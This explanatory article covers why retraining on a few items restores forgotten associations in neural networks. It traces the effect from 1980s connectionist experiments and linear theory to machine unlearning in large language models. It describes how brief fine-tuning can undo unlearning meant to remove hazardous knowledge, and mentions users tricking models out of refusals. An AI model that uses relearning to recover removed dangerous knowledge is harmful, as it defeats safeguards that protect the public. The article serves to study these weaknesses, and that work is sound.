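# Why retraining on a few examples brings back knowledge a model was made to forget

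## What does it mean for retrained items to bring back others?

A neural network that has lost a set of facts will often regain many of them after retraining on only a few. Suppose a network that once knew the capital of every country now gives wrong answers. Retraining it on France and Peru may also correct its answer for Mongolia, although Mongolia was not in the retraining data. Researchers first reported the effect in 1986, in a small simulated network, and psychologists adopted it as a model of how people recover memories. Developers now try to delete private, copyrighted or dangerous material from large language models (LLMs), the networks behind chatbots, but a little further training often undoes the deletion.

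### Weights and associations

A network is a long calculation. Numbers enter at one side, pass along connections between simple units, and leave as other numbers at the far side. Each connection multiplies whatever passes along it by a number of its own, the weight, and training consists of changing the weights. In the simplest case, with one output unit and nothing between it and the inputs, the output y is a weighted sum of the inputs:

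y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A neural network learns a fact as an association, or item, which pairs an input with the output the network should give for it. An item might pair a question with its answer, or a written word with its meaning. Training uses a measure of error, such as the squared difference between the desired and actual output, summed over all the items. Gradient descent finds which way a small change to each weight would lower the error, moves all the weights slightly that way, and repeats. Fine-tuning is the same procedure on a model that has already had its main training. For a language model, the items are stretches of text, and the error is large when the model gives a low probability to the word that comes next.

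A network with n weights can be represented as a single point in an n-dimensional space, called the weight space, where each weight has its own axis. Training moves the point. So does anything that makes the network lose its facts, whether random noise, the removal of connections, training on something else or deliberate unlearning. In each case, "damage" means the change in the weights that made the network lose those facts.

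### One unit per fact, or many weights for each

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts two ways a network can represent things. In a local representation, each thing has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each thing is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things. The weights in a distributed scheme are shared in the same way. Each item is spread over many weights and each weight serves many items, so no single place in the network holds a particular item.

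A small example with three facts and four weights shows the difference. Fact A should produce the output 4, fact B 6 and fact C 3, and these numbers follow no rule. In local storage, A switches on only the first input, B only the second and C only the third, so weights of 4, 6, 3 and 0 give the right answers. If we corrupt the first weight, A goes wrong while B and C stay right. If we corrupt all four weights and retrain on A, only the first weight changes, so B and C remain as wrong as before.

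For distributed storage, suppose A switches on inputs 1, 2 and 4, B switches on inputs 1, 3 and 4, and C switches on inputs 2, 3 and 4. The weights 2, −1, 1 and 3 now give the right answers (for A, 2 − 1 + 3 = 4), and every weight contributes to at least two facts. The table shows this network after two kinds of damage, each followed by retraining on A alone. It also includes a blank network for comparison. Gradient descent divides each correction equally among the three weights that A uses.

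| State of the network | Weights | A (should be 4) | B (should be 6) | C (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 2, −1, 1, 3 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| First kind of damage | 2, −1, 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| … then retrained on A | 3, 0, 1, 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Second kind of damage | −1, −1, 4, 3 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| … then retrained on A | 0, 0, 4, 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Blank, never trained | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
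| … then taught A | 1.33, 1.33, 0, 1.33 | 4 | 2.67 | 2.67 |

The first kind of damage wipes out the fourth weight, which every fact uses, so all three outputs fall by 3. Retraining on A then adds 1 to each of A's weights, which reduces the errors on B and C from 3 to 1 even though neither was retrained. The second kind of damage lowers the first weight by 3 and raises the third by 3. B is still correct after this damage, but retraining on A puts it off by 2 and increases the error on C from 3 to 5. When inputs overlap like these, retraining one fact is bound to change the outputs for the others, but two hand-picked cases aren't enough to tell whether it tends to repair them.

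### Learn, lose, retrain, test

Experiments on the effect, old and new, share one protocol.

1. Train a network on a full set of associations.
2. Damage it, and measure how badly it now does on the items that the retraining will leave out. These are the held-out items.
3. Retrain it on other examples, the relearn set. In the classic form these are the rest of the lost items.
4. Test the held-out items again.

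Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, measure the outcome as δ = E_pre − E_post, the error on the held-out items before retraining minus the error after it. They call it free-lunch learning when δ is positive, because performance on the held-out items has improved without practice. They also describe an earlier experiment in which volunteers learned the positions of letters on a non-standard keyboard, had time to forget them, and then relearned some. The positions they had not relearned came back too.

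*Erase or Hide?* (2025) applies the protocol to a version of the language model Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters (weights). Each of five common unlearning methods reduced the model's accuracy on a chosen set of facts to 0 per cent. Fine-tuning on a tenth of those facts then raised accuracy on the other nine-tenths to more than 60 per cent in the worst case. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies another version of the experiment, in which the relearn set contains only harmless-looking material and none of the lost content. Recovery in this version is called benign relearning.

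### Savings, spillover and generalisation

A better score after retraining can have several causes, and they call for different comparisons.

Savings concern the retrained items themselves, which a network relearns faster than it first learned them. Counting training steps is not enough to show this, because a damaged network often starts from a better score than a blank one. A fair test compares relearning with first-time learning from the same score or, for an unlearned language model, with learning by a model that never saw the items. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) includes such a test, in which models were fine-tuned on the items that unlearning had removed. Models unlearned with several standard methods regained the items quickly. A new method, DareU, slowed relearning, but it was still faster than learning by a model retrained without the data.

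Spillover is the improvement on held-out items caused by training on the relearn set. Any training might produce the same improvement, perhaps by restoring the general form of the answers, so the control is the same damaged network after equal training on associations it never learned before. Stone and Jupp proved that, in networks that compute a weighted sum, relearning old associations improves held-out items more, on average, than learning new ones of the same kind.

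Generalisation is improvement on held-out items that would occur even in a network that had never learned them. In the last two rows of the table, a blank network that learns only A moves from 0 to 2.67 on both B and C, closer to the target each time. It has no memory of B or C to recover, and improves only because the inputs overlap and the targets are positive. The control must therefore be a network that gets the same relearn set without the original learning, and only the gain beyond that control counts as recovered memory. In *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models*, Atkins and Murre (1998) likewise distinguish recovery, which depends on the original learning, from generalisation, which does not.

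Stone and Jupp limit generalisation in another way, by assuming no more associations than weights. If there were far more examples than weights, all drawn from one smooth rule, learning either half of the set would determine the rule and therefore the answers to the other half. Learning half of a small set doesn't determine the remaining answers.

Comparing an unlearned model with one retrained from scratch without the forgotten data can change the conclusion about whether knowledge remained. *UNO* (2025) tested this on image generators by training each unlearned model on 20 examples of the class it was supposed to have forgotten, for 50 weight updates. On handwritten digits, every unlearned model then produced less of that class than the model retrained from scratch, so the recovery was not evidence of leftover knowledge. On celebrity photographs, every unlearned model produced more of the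 forgotten class than the model retrained from scratch.

### Unlearning and the model it tries to imitate

Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. The items to remove form the forget set, and the material to protect forms the retain set. Much of the demand for unlearning comes from legal concerns. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) point out in *Forget What Comes Next* that language models can reproduce personal information and copyrighted text from their training data. Data-protection rules in the EU, the US and China now include a right to be forgotten.

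The other motive for unlearning is safety. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a proxy measure of dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, and proposed unlearning as a safeguard. A user who tricks a model into dropping its refusals gains little if the model lacks the knowledge. This safeguard works only if the knowledge stays lost, and Li and colleagues give irrecoverability as a main reason for unlearning.

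The sure way to make a model lack some knowledge is to retrain it from scratch on the retain set alone, which *The Unseen Threat* (2026) calls exact unlearning. But this takes far too much compute to repeat for every deletion request. Practical methods instead adjust the existing weights to try to make the model behave like the retrained one, which is how *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) defines success. The retrained model is also the natural control for generalisation, because it has seen everything except the forget set. If an unlearned model recovers more of the forget set than the retrained model learns from the same relearn set, it still held some of that information.

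Four methods recur in the experiments:

- Gradient ascent is training in reverse: it changes the weights so as to raise the error on the forget set. Items that are already lost keep pushing the weights about as hard as before, and if the process runs on, the model collapses into gibberish.
- Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, designed to prevent that collapse, compares the probability of each forget-set answer with its probability under the original model. The push weakens as the answer becomes less likely than it was.
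- SCRUB, from Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, keeps the original model as a fixed "teacher" and trains a copy of it. The training pulls the copy's outputs towards the teacher's on the retain set and away from them on the forget set.
- Representation misdirection (RMU) acts on the network's internal activity rather than on its answers. As *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes it, the method pushes the activity that forget-set text produces towards a random vector and holds the activity for retained text near its original values.

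Such methods can appear to work very well on ordinary tests. An early form of RMU, which pushed the model's activations towards a "novice" direction instead of a random one, lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on Li and colleagues' biology questions from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent, where guessing scores 25. The model's score on a broad test of general knowledge fell by only 1.5 points.

### Why recovery is a puzzle

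Suppose the facts in a set are independent, like the entries in a telephone book, where one person's number gives no clue to another's. If a network has truly lost these facts, retraining it on some of them should teach it nothing about the others. If the held-out facts come back anyway, then the facts were not independent, the network had not truly lost them, or both.

Retraining on some facts may improve answers about others because the facts have something in common and the network generalises. Experimenters can make that unlikely by pairing inputs and outputs at random. The weights may also still have held the facts when the network could no longer answer correctly. That happened in the toy network, where the first kind of damage made all three answers wrong but left three of the four weights unchanged.

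Leftover traces do not fully explain why retraining on some items should bring back others, and Hinton and colleagues gave a good reason to expect that it would not. They argued that when a distributed network stores a pattern, many small weight changes all help that pattern. For an unrelated pattern, some of those changes help and others hinder, so their effects mostly cancel. Yet the same chapter reports a damaged network in which words left out of the retraining came back. Stone and Jupp illustrate the effect with a person who has forgotten both French and how to unicycle. If one set of neurons stored both, relearning to unicycle could improve that person's French.

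## How was the effect discovered in damaged networks?

Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski first reported the effect in *Learning and Relearning in Boltzmann Machines* (1986). They trained a small network to go from a word's spelling to its meaning, damaged it, and retrained it on all but a few of the words. A year later, Hinton and David Plaut obtained a similar result with a different kind of network and a different kind of damage. The two experiments gave different results for how much retraining the effect needs.

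### Twenty words with random meanings

The 1986 network had three layers. The bottom layer had 30 letter units, ten for each position in a three-letter word, so every word switched on exactly three of them. The top layer had 30 meaning units, each standing for one feature that a meaning might have. The middle layer had 20 intermediate units, each connected to every letter unit and every meaning unit. The letter units had no direct connections to the meaning units, so the network could link a word to its meaning only through the middle layer.

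Hinton and Sejnowski taught the network 20 words. They chose the words' meanings at random, giving each meaning unit a one-in-five chance of belonging to each word.

The network was a Boltzmann machine, in which each unit is either on or off and switches at random, with odds that depend on the input from its neighbours. To have the network read a word, the experimenter fixes the letter units and lets the other units switch until they settle into a stable pattern. The learning procedure measures how often two connected units are on together when the correct meaning is held in place and when the network runs freely, then adjusts the weight between them to shrink the difference.

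The network had 20 intermediate units for 20 words, enough to give each word its own unit, but it shared units among words instead. When Hinton and colleagues removed a single intermediate unit, the error rate usually rose slightly for several words. If each word had been stored in its own unit, the network would have lost one word completely. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network gave 140 wrong answers, and 83 of those were exactly the meaning of another word it had learned. The researchers compared these errors to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which a person with brain damage may see "peach" and say "apricot".

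### Noise, and a quick recovery

For the relearning experiments, Hinton and Sejnowski started from a network that answered 99.3 per cent of tests correctly. They added a random number between −22 and 22 to the weight of every connection of the intermediate units. The weights had an average size of 21.5, so the noise could cancel a typical weight or double it. Accuracy fell to 64.3 per cent.

When the damaged network was retrained on all 20 words, it improved much faster than it had from the same score, 64.3 per cent, during its first training. This faster relearning is savings in the strict sense. The network was evidently in a different state after the damage, even though its score was the same, and Hinton and Sejnowski explained the difference by the shape of the error in weight space.

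In their account, the error is the height of a landscape over weight space, with long, narrow ravines that have steep walls and very gently sloping floors. A network learning for the first time soon drops to the floor of a ravine, where progress is slow. Moving along the floor leads to a lower error, but the steepest slope at almost any point is down a wall, so gradient descent mostly corrects small drifts from side to side.

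Adding noise to a trained network moves it in a random direction from the low end of the ravine. With 1,200 connections, the network can move in 1,200 independent directions, and most of them lead up a wall. The damaged network therefore ends up high on the wall but close to where it began, and the steepest way down takes it almost straight back. A half-trained network with the same score still has to travel along most of the ravine floor.

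This explains why the retrained words came back fast, but not why words left out of the retraining came back too, since the error that retraining reduces depends only on the retrained words.

### Two words left out

Hinton and Sejnowski damaged the network with noise again and retrained it on 18 of the 20 words. It got the other two words right in 30 tests out of 100 before retraining and 90 out of 100 afterwards. They repeated the test with a different pair of words held out, and the score rose from 17 to 98.

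Ordinary generalisation can hardly account for gains this large. An answer counted as correct when the network produced the right pattern over 30 meaning units, and the patterns were random. If the network had never learned a word, its best guess would be to leave every unit off, which would be right about once in 800 tries.

The next result was less encouraging. When they retrained the network on only 15 words, its performance on the other five became slightly worse.

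Their explanation starts from the fact that even a random list contains patterns. Among 20 arbitrary words, three of the four that begin with a certain letter may happen to share a feature of meaning. A network that has to store everything in shared weights can use such coincidences to store the words more efficiently. One intermediate unit can handle the shared feature for all the words that have it, while other units handle the exceptions. During the original training, all 20 words influenced which coincidences the network used. The noise blurred this arrangement but didn't replace it with another. When retraining on 18 words restored it, the answers to the other two also came back, because the arrangement had been formed to fit them too.

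The account also suggests why retraining on 15 words failed to bring back the other five. A smaller relearn set can be fitted in more ways, and some of those ways will be wrong for the words left out. But Hinton and Sejnowski did not measure which coincidences their network used, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. The evidence is also thin, consisting of recovery in two choices of two omitted words and a slight decline when five were omitted.

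Hinton and colleagues gave a simpler account in the same volume. Every weight helps store the words used in retraining, so retraining tends to remove noise from every weight, including those that help store the omitted words. Unrehearsed words would not recover this way if each word were stored locally, so they called the recovery of unrehearsed items "a qualitative signature of distributed representations". This account does not rely on coincidences in the word list, and it does not by itself explain why leaving out five words should do harm.

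### A hundred pairs and ten reminders

Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, moved the experiment to an ordinary layered network trained by gradient descent. It had 10 input units, 100 units in the middle and 10 output units. They chose 100 of the 1,024 possible strings of ten 0s and 1s as inputs and gave each a random string of the same kind as its target. After 1,300 passes through the full list, the network had learned all 100 pairs perfectly.

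This time, Hinton and Plaut damaged the network by training it on five new random pairs for 400 passes, without any of the old ones. Learning the new pairs interfered with the old, as later learning usually does in networks of this kind. They then retrained the network on some of the old pairs and tracked the average error of an output unit over the first 20 passes, separately for the pairs they were retraining and those they were not.

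When they retrained the network on 50 of the old pairs, the other 50 at first improved almost as much. The same happened when they retrained it on only 10 pairs and left out 90. They explained this much as Hinton and colleagues had the year before, saying that retraining pushes all the weights back towards their old values.

They also expected a similar effect in people. If someone learns two unrelated sets of associations at the same time, using the same units in the brain, practising one set should substantially improve the other. They knew of many anecdotes but no well-controlled study, and they named two things that might hide the effect. With enough training, networks tend to give unrelated items separate units, so the two sets would share fewer of them. The freshly practised answers might also come to mind so readily that they block the others.

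### Fast weights and the blurred photograph

Hinton and Plaut wanted to restore a network's old memories temporarily without losing newer ones. Retraining on old material normally damages whatever the network has learned since. They therefore gave each connection two weights. The slow weight changes gradually and holds long-term knowledge. The fast weight changes more quickly but also decays, losing 1 per cent of its size after every update. The connection's effective weight is the sum of the two.

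Call the slow weights after the original training W, and the change that the five new pairs made to them N. Just before retraining, the fast weights have decayed almost to zero and the network is running on W + N. A short spell of retraining on old pairs then acts mainly on the fast weights, which take on a set of values N′:

W + N + N′, where N′ is roughly −N

After retraining, the fast weights approximately cancel the interference, which restores the old associations, including many that were not retrained. When the fast weights decay, N′ disappears and the network returns to W + N, with its new knowledge intact. Spillover does not depend on having two weights per connection. Hinton and Plaut point out that their analysis also applies to a network with only one.

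They compared the procedure to correcting a blurred photograph. Someone takes a sharp picture of a computer screen, and then an office mate borrows the camera and changes the focus. Instead of refocusing, the photographer takes a second, blurred picture of the same screen and works out what correction would turn it into the first. The same correction will sharpen any other picture taken with the camera in that state. The retrained pairs are like the screen, and the held-out pairs are like the subjects of the other pictures.

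The comparison with a blurred photograph shows why a few examples might be enough. If one disturbance has damaged everything, a few items may reveal what it was. But the disturbance is harder to identify in the network. One photograph can contain enough detail to estimate a blur quite well, whereas ten retrained pairs supply only 100 output values, and the network has 2,110 weights and biases (a bias is an adjustable constant added to a unit's input). Many different corrections would fit the ten pairs, and most of them would leave part of N in place.

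### Why did one network need most of its items?

Hinton and Sejnowski saw large gains when they retrained nine-tenths of the words and a slight loss when they retrained three-quarters. Hinton and Plaut saw improvement after retraining a tenth of the pairs. The experiments differ in so many ways that no single difference clearly explains the contrasting results.

| | Hinton and Sejnowski | Hinton and Plaut |
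|---|---|---|
| Network | Boltzmann machine, 30–20–30 units | Layered network, 10–100–10 units |
| Items | 20 | 100 |
| Damage | Random noise on the weights | Learning five new pairs |
| Input units on for each item | 3 of 30 | About 5 of 10 |
| Share of items retrained | 90 or 75 per cent | 50 or 10 per cent |
| Measure on held-out items | Correct answers after retraining | Average error over the first 20 passes |

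Much of the conflict may come only from how the experiments measured recovery. Average error on the held-out items can fall early in retraining without the network getting those items right. Hinton and Plaut's result doesn't show how many of the 90 unpractised pairs the network could answer correctly at any point, and they say the effect fades as retraining continues. Stone and Jupp later described the recovery in such experiments as "usually small and transient". The five words in the 1986 experiment may also have improved for a while and then got worse again.

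The length of retraining can determine whether a damaged network gets better or worse at words left out of the retraining. In cybertronai's *Grapheme-sememe synthetic word reading*, a modern re-creation of the 1986 experiment, a 30–20–30 network trained by gradient descent lost half its weights and was then retrained on 18 of its 20 words. Over 30 runs of 50 passes each, the share of correct meaning units for the other two words rose by an average of 2 percentage points, with results ranging from a 10-point loss to a 15-point gain. With 200 passes, the average became a 5-point loss. The test is a poor guide to the size of the original effect because the deleted weights stayed at zero and could not return to their old values. The words' meanings also shared features by design, whereas the 1986 meanings were random. With independent random meanings, this version showed no recovery.

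The kind of damage may matter as well. Noise disturbs every weight independently. Learning five new pairs for 400 passes probably pulls the answers to all the old inputs in some common directions, towards the five new outputs, and retraining on a handful of old pairs would be enough to reverse this shared pull. That would help to explain why retraining on a tenth of the pairs restored so much. But Harvey and Stone (1995), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, rebuilt the 1987 network and found that recovery lasted longer after noise than after interference of equal size, though they retrained it on unrelated pairs instead of old ones. Stone and Jupp (2008), in *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, report that another form of forgetting, letting the weights decay, prevents the recovery.

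Input coding gives a firmer reason why retraining on a few examples could restore so much in 1987. Retraining on an item changes the weights leading out of an input unit only if the item switches that unit on. In Hinton and Plaut's network, each input unit was on for about half the pairs, so the chance that ten retrained pairs would all miss a particular unit was about one in a thousand, and practically every weight got some correction. In the word network, each letter unit was on for only about two of the 20 words. If the letters were evenly spread, a given letter of a held-out word had a 15 per cent chance of appearing in none of the 18 retrained words, in which case retraining could not correct the noise on that letter's connections.

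With 15 retrained words, the same chance rises only to 21 per cent. So the coding can help to explain the contrast between the two networks, but it hardly explains why large gains in one of them turned into a slight loss when three more words were left out. Networks that map words to meanings also don't always need retraining on nine-tenths of their items to recover the rest. In *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks*, Plaut (1992) retrained a related network on half of its 40 words, and the other half recovered considerably after some kinds of damage. However, the words' meanings fell into categories, so they had more in common than random meanings would.

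The spillover also depends on the values that stand for "on" and "off". Hinton and Plaut used 1 and 0, so any two of their inputs tended to share some active units. With 1 and −1, agreements and disagreements between two random inputs mostly cancel, and they calculated that the spillover between a single pair of items then shrinks as the number of inputs grows. cybertronai's *Fast weights with rehearsal* used random inputs of 1s and −1s, 50 units long, in a network with no middle layer. Retraining on five of 20 old pairs raised accuracy on those five by 22 percentage points and on the other 15 by 0.9. The project's write-up attributes the difference to the lack of shared structure in random patterns, but Hinton and Plaut's patterns were random too.

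## Why should repairing one association repair an unrelated one?

A damaged network's errors on two unrelated facts can be related, because the same damage caused both, partly by changing weights that both facts use. Retraining on one fact corrects some of those weights, so the network usually improves on the other too. Hinton and Plaut made this argument geometrically in 1987, and Stone and Jupp proved a stronger form of it twenty years later, both for networks that compute a weighted sum. Applied directly to a model with billions of weights, though, Stone and Jupp's result implies that retraining on a few examples should do almost nothing. To explain why it does restore knowledge in such models, we need to ask which of the result's assumptions don't hold for them.

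### Two lines and a circle

The smallest network that shows the effect has two inputs connected directly to one output. It has two weights, so its weight space is a plane. The network gets item A right when w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ equals A's target, and the weights that satisfy this equation form a straight line. Item B gives a second line. Only the point O, where the lines cross, produces both right answers, and training on both items ends there.

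Suppose damage moves the weights a distance r from O in a random direction, so that the damaged network lies somewhere on a circle around O. If we then retrain very slightly on A, gradient descent takes the steepest way down A's error, which moves the weights towards line A, at right angles to it. Whether this also brings the network closer to line B depends on where on the circle it started.

The two lines cut the circle into four arcs, two long and two short unless the lines are perpendicular. A step towards line A also leads towards line B if it starts from a long arc, but away from line B if it starts from a short one. A random point is more likely to fall on a long arc, so retraining on A is more likely to help B than to harm it. If the lines cross at 60 degrees, the long arcs cover 240 of the circle's 360 degrees, so the first step helps B two times out of three. If they cross at 90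 degrees, a step towards line A runs parallel to line B and doesn't affect B.

The argument works for any r, as long as the damage is equally likely to point in every direction from O. Hinton and Plaut had at first thought that the damaged network needed to be close to O. The argument also works for any targets, because changing B's target slides line B sideways without turning it, and the angle between the lines depends only on the two inputs. So B can recover even though its target has nothing to do with A's.

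### How much does one item help another?

To quantify the effect, Hinton and Plaut analysed a single linear output unit with any number of inputs, each either 0 or 1. The unit has learned A and B perfectly. Damage then adds independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every weight. The error on A, e_A, is the sum of the noise on the weights from A's active inputs, and the error on B, e_B, is the sum of the noise on the weights from B's.

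A gradient step on A changes each of A's active weights by −εe_A, where ε is a small learning rate. Let n_ab be the number of inputs active in both items. The step shifts B's output by −εe_A n_ab, and B's error, measured as ½e_B², falls by about

ε × e_A × e_B × n_ab

This is positive when the two errors have the same sign. Noise on weights that only one item uses is as likely to push the errors apart as together, so on average it contributes nothing to the product e_A × e_B. Noise on the shared weights enters both errors identically, and contributes n_ab σ². The average improvement in B is therefore εσ² n_ab². A step on B itself would have improved B by εσ² n_b² on average, where n_b is the number of B's active inputs. Dividing one by the other gives the transfer from A to B:

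transfer = n_ab² / n_b²

The overlap is squared because it both makes the errors resemble each other and determines how much of the correction to A reaches B. The damage connects B's error with A's, which also answers the objection from Hinton and colleagues that the weight changes for one pattern should help and hinder an unrelated pattern about equally. They would if the two errors were unconnected.

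In the four-weight example near the start, A and B each use three inputs and share two, so the average transfer is (2/3)², or 0.44. Individual cases vary around that average. Retraining on A helped B and C after the first kind of damage, which gave all three facts the same error. It harmed C after the second kind, which gave A and C opposite errors.

In Hinton and Plaut's simulation, each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so about half of the inputs are active in B and about a quarter are active in both items. The transfer is then (1/4)² / (1/2)² = 0.25, however many inputs the network has. This figure is a ratio of two averages, as in the derivation above, although Hinton and Plaut present it as the average cosine of the angle between the two items' gradients. The average cosine is about 0.17, because the errors on two such items have the same sign only two times out of three.

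A transfer of 0.25 may seem modest, but the contributions add up. Suppose we retrain on 50 of 100 items. An item that we leave out receives 50 contributions of 0.25. A retrained item receives 1 from itself and 0.25 from each of the other 49. At the start of retraining, the ratio of the two improvements is

50 × 0.25 / (1 + 49 × 0.25) = 0.94

With only 10 of the 100 items, the ratio is 2.5 / 3.25, or 0.77. This is why the curves for retrained and held-out pairs were so close together in the 1987 experiment. The first figure agreed well with Hinton and Plaut's simulations of networks without a middle layer. They found layered networks like the one in their main experiment hard to analyse, and offered the formula only as a guide to them.

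### Gradient alignment

The same reasoning applies to any network if gradients take the place of inputs. Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019), in *Stiffness*, start from two examples whose gradients are g₁ and g₂. A small step of size ε on the first example changes the error on the second by

−ε g₁ · g₂

They measure the relation between the examples either by the sign of this product or by the cosine of the angle between the gradients, called the gradient alignment. The cosine is 1 when training on either example would change the weights in the same direction, and 0 when a small step on one leaves the other unaffected. It is negative when training on one makes the model worse on the other.

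For a linear unit, an item's gradient is its error multiplied by its input. The alignment of two items is therefore the cosine between their inputs, with the sign reversed if their errors have opposite signs. Because errors change during training, alignment depends on the state of the network as well as on the examples. In image classifiers, Fort and colleagues found that alignment fell towards zero once a network began to overfit, even for images of the same class. A network that has memorised a list of arbitrary facts may well be in a similar condition, with tiny remaining errors that have little in common until some damage gives them a common cause. Alignment measured before the damage could then be a poor guide to spillover afterwards. Yoon and colleagues measured alignment in language models after unlearning, using different kinds of relearn sets.

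### Why the effect fades, and when it is small

Hinton and Plaut used the circle again to explain why spillover weakens as retraining continues. Each step on A moves the network towards line A in proportion to its distance from that line. These steps squeeze the circle of starting points into an ellipse stretched along line A. As the ellipse flattens, the share of starting points from which another step would help B falls towards one half. By then, retraining has removed most of what the two errors had in common.

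The early gains can persist, however. With lines at 60 degrees, relearning A completely lowers B's expected squared error by a quarter. It reduces B's error for 59 per cent of the starting points, compared with 67 per cent for the first small step. Stone and Jupp averaged over all pairs of random inputs in a two-weight network and found that complete relearning helps with probability 0.68. The same average for the first step is 0.75.

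When the inputs are 1 and −1, and so average zero, the same kind of calculation gives a small spillover between single items. The overlap of two random items is then a sum of n random steps of 1 or −1, so it averages zero and its square averages n. An item's overlap with itself is n, which squares to n², so the transfer is n/n², or 1/n. That is 0.1 for ten inputs and 0.001 for a thousand.

This explains much of the weak spillover in cybertronai's simulation with 50 such inputs. When five pairs are retrained, the formula predicts that the other pairs will at first improve about 9 per cent as much as the retrained ones. In the simulation, accuracy on the other pairs rose 4 per cent as much. The first figure is for error and the second for accuracy, but both are small.

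Hinton and Plaut pointed out that larger networks can also hold more items, which offsets the smaller transfer. If a network has learned as many items as it has inputs and we retrain on half of them, the held-out half initially improves about a third as much as the retrained half, whether there are 100 inputs or 1,000. The relative improvement in this case depends on the ratio of retrained items to weights.

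### Relearning as projection

Stone and Jupp worked out what happens when relearning runs to completion. Their network also has one linear output unit, with n weights. It learns n₁ + n₂ items, where n₁ + n₂ ≤ n, and then damage shifts its weights in a random direction. The network relearns n₂ of the items and is tested for error on the other n₁. The inputs also point in random directions, so they average zero.

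The derivation extends the two-line picture to n dimensions.

1. Each item restricts the weights that give the right answer to a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the whole space. In a plane that surface is a line. The weights that satisfy all n₂ relearned items form a surface with n − n₂ dimensions, and the original weights lie on it.
2. Gradient descent changes the weights only along combinations of the relearned inputs. It therefore takes the network to the nearest point on the surface. This is an orthogonal projection, like dropping a perpendicular from a point to a line.
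3. The damage v has one part that lies in the n₂ dimensions of the relearned inputs and another part that lies in the remaining n − n₂. Relearning removes the first part entirely and leaves the second untouched.
4. A random direction has, on average, the same squared length in every dimension. Relearning therefore removes a share n₂/n of the squared length of v.
5. A held-out item with input x has squared error (x · v)². For a random x, the average of this is proportional to the squared length of v, so the expected error on held-out items also falls by the share n₂/n.

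In a network with two weights, relearning one item halves the expected error on the other. With 100 weights and 50 relearned items, the expected reduction is again one half. Stone and Jupp simulated each case 1,000 times and got the predicted average in both, but individual results varied much more in the two-weight network, where relearning often made the other item worse. With 100 weights, the results clustered closely around 0.5.

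Because relearning is a projection, it also never takes the network further from its original weights, O. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022) uses the same geometry for networks that learn one task after another. If some set of weights solves all the tasks, fitting each new task never moves the network further from that solution. The error on a particular held-out item can still rise, because the network can move closer to O while moving further from one of the lines that pass through O.

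### The four theorems

Stone and Jupp's first theorem is that relearning some of the items is more likely than not to improve the rest. The proof pairs each damaged network with an equally likely mirror image on the other side of the surface in step 1. Relearning takes both networks to the same point. If p is the part of the damage that relearning removes and q is the part that stays, the two networks start with damage q + p and q − p, and both end with damage q. Before relearning, their squared errors on the held-out items add up to at least twice the error that q causes alone. So if relearning makes one network worse on those items, it must improve the other by at least as much.

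By the second theorem, the expected fall in squared error for each held-out item is n₂/n² times the average squared length of an input times the average squared length of the damage. This is the share n₂/n from the derivation, so a network that has forgotten more should recover proportionally more.

According to the third theorem, recovery becomes practically certain in large networks if the numbers of relearned and held-out items stay fixed fractions of the number of weights. When a network has as many items as weights and relearns half of the items, Stone and Jupp's lower bound on the probability of recovery is about 0.90 for 100 weights and 0.99 for 1,000. The true probabilities are higher because the proof uses a very conservative inequality.

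The fourth theorem is that learning new items helps less, on average, than relearning the same number of old ones. Fitting new items also removes the old damage in n₂ dimensions, but it then moves the weights within those dimensions to meet targets that the original network never met, which adds new damage to its memory of the old items.

The theorems show that spillover need not be transient in a linear network, but that it shrinks quickly when the network has spare weights. If a network with 100 weights has learned 100 items and relearns 90 of them, the error on the remaining 10 is expected to fall by 90%. With 1,000 weights and the same 100 items, it is expected to fall by only 9%. Random inputs overlap less in a larger space, so the corrections for the relearned items hardly affect the others. Stone and Jupp suggested that the brain might strengthen the effect by pruning unused connections.

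### Why a few examples can matter in a very large network

By the second theorem, relearning 1,000 facts in a language model with 3 billion weights would remove one three-millionth of the error on the other forgotten facts. Even if each fact imposed a hundred separate constraints, the share would be only about one in 30,000. Yet in the experiment from *Erase or Hide?*, fine-tuning a model of this size on a tenth of its forgotten facts brought back many of the others.

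The theorem assumes that inputs have no direction in common and that damage is equally likely to point anywhere. Neither is likely to hold in a language model after unlearning. The following calculation is new here rather than taken from the literature. It keeps the linear output unit and changes only those two assumptions. For the inputs, it borrows a form that Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, use to model how networks store facts:

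kᵢ = √α μ + √(1−α) eᵢ

Here kᵢ is the input for item i, μ is a vector shared by all the items, and eᵢ is a vector specific to item i. The vectors μ and eᵢ all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the shared component and equals the cosine between any two different inputs.

Let the damage lie entirely along the shared direction, as a displacement dμ. Every item then has the same error, √α d. Now retrain on m of the items until their errors are gone. Gradient descent can only add combinations of the relearned inputs to the weights, and because the relearned items all start with the same error, it subtracts the same amount c of each. The output for a relearned item falls by c from its own input and by cα from each of the m − 1 others. To cancel the error, we need

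c × (1 + (m − 1)α) = √α d

The output for a held-out item falls by cα for each of the m relearned inputs, or cmα in total. Dividing this by the original error gives the share of every held-out item's error that retraining removes:

share removed = mα / (1 − α + mα)

The result does not depend on the number of weights, as long as the network is large enough for the item-specific parts to be at right angles to each other.

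| Shared strength α | 1 item retrained | 5 items | 10 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
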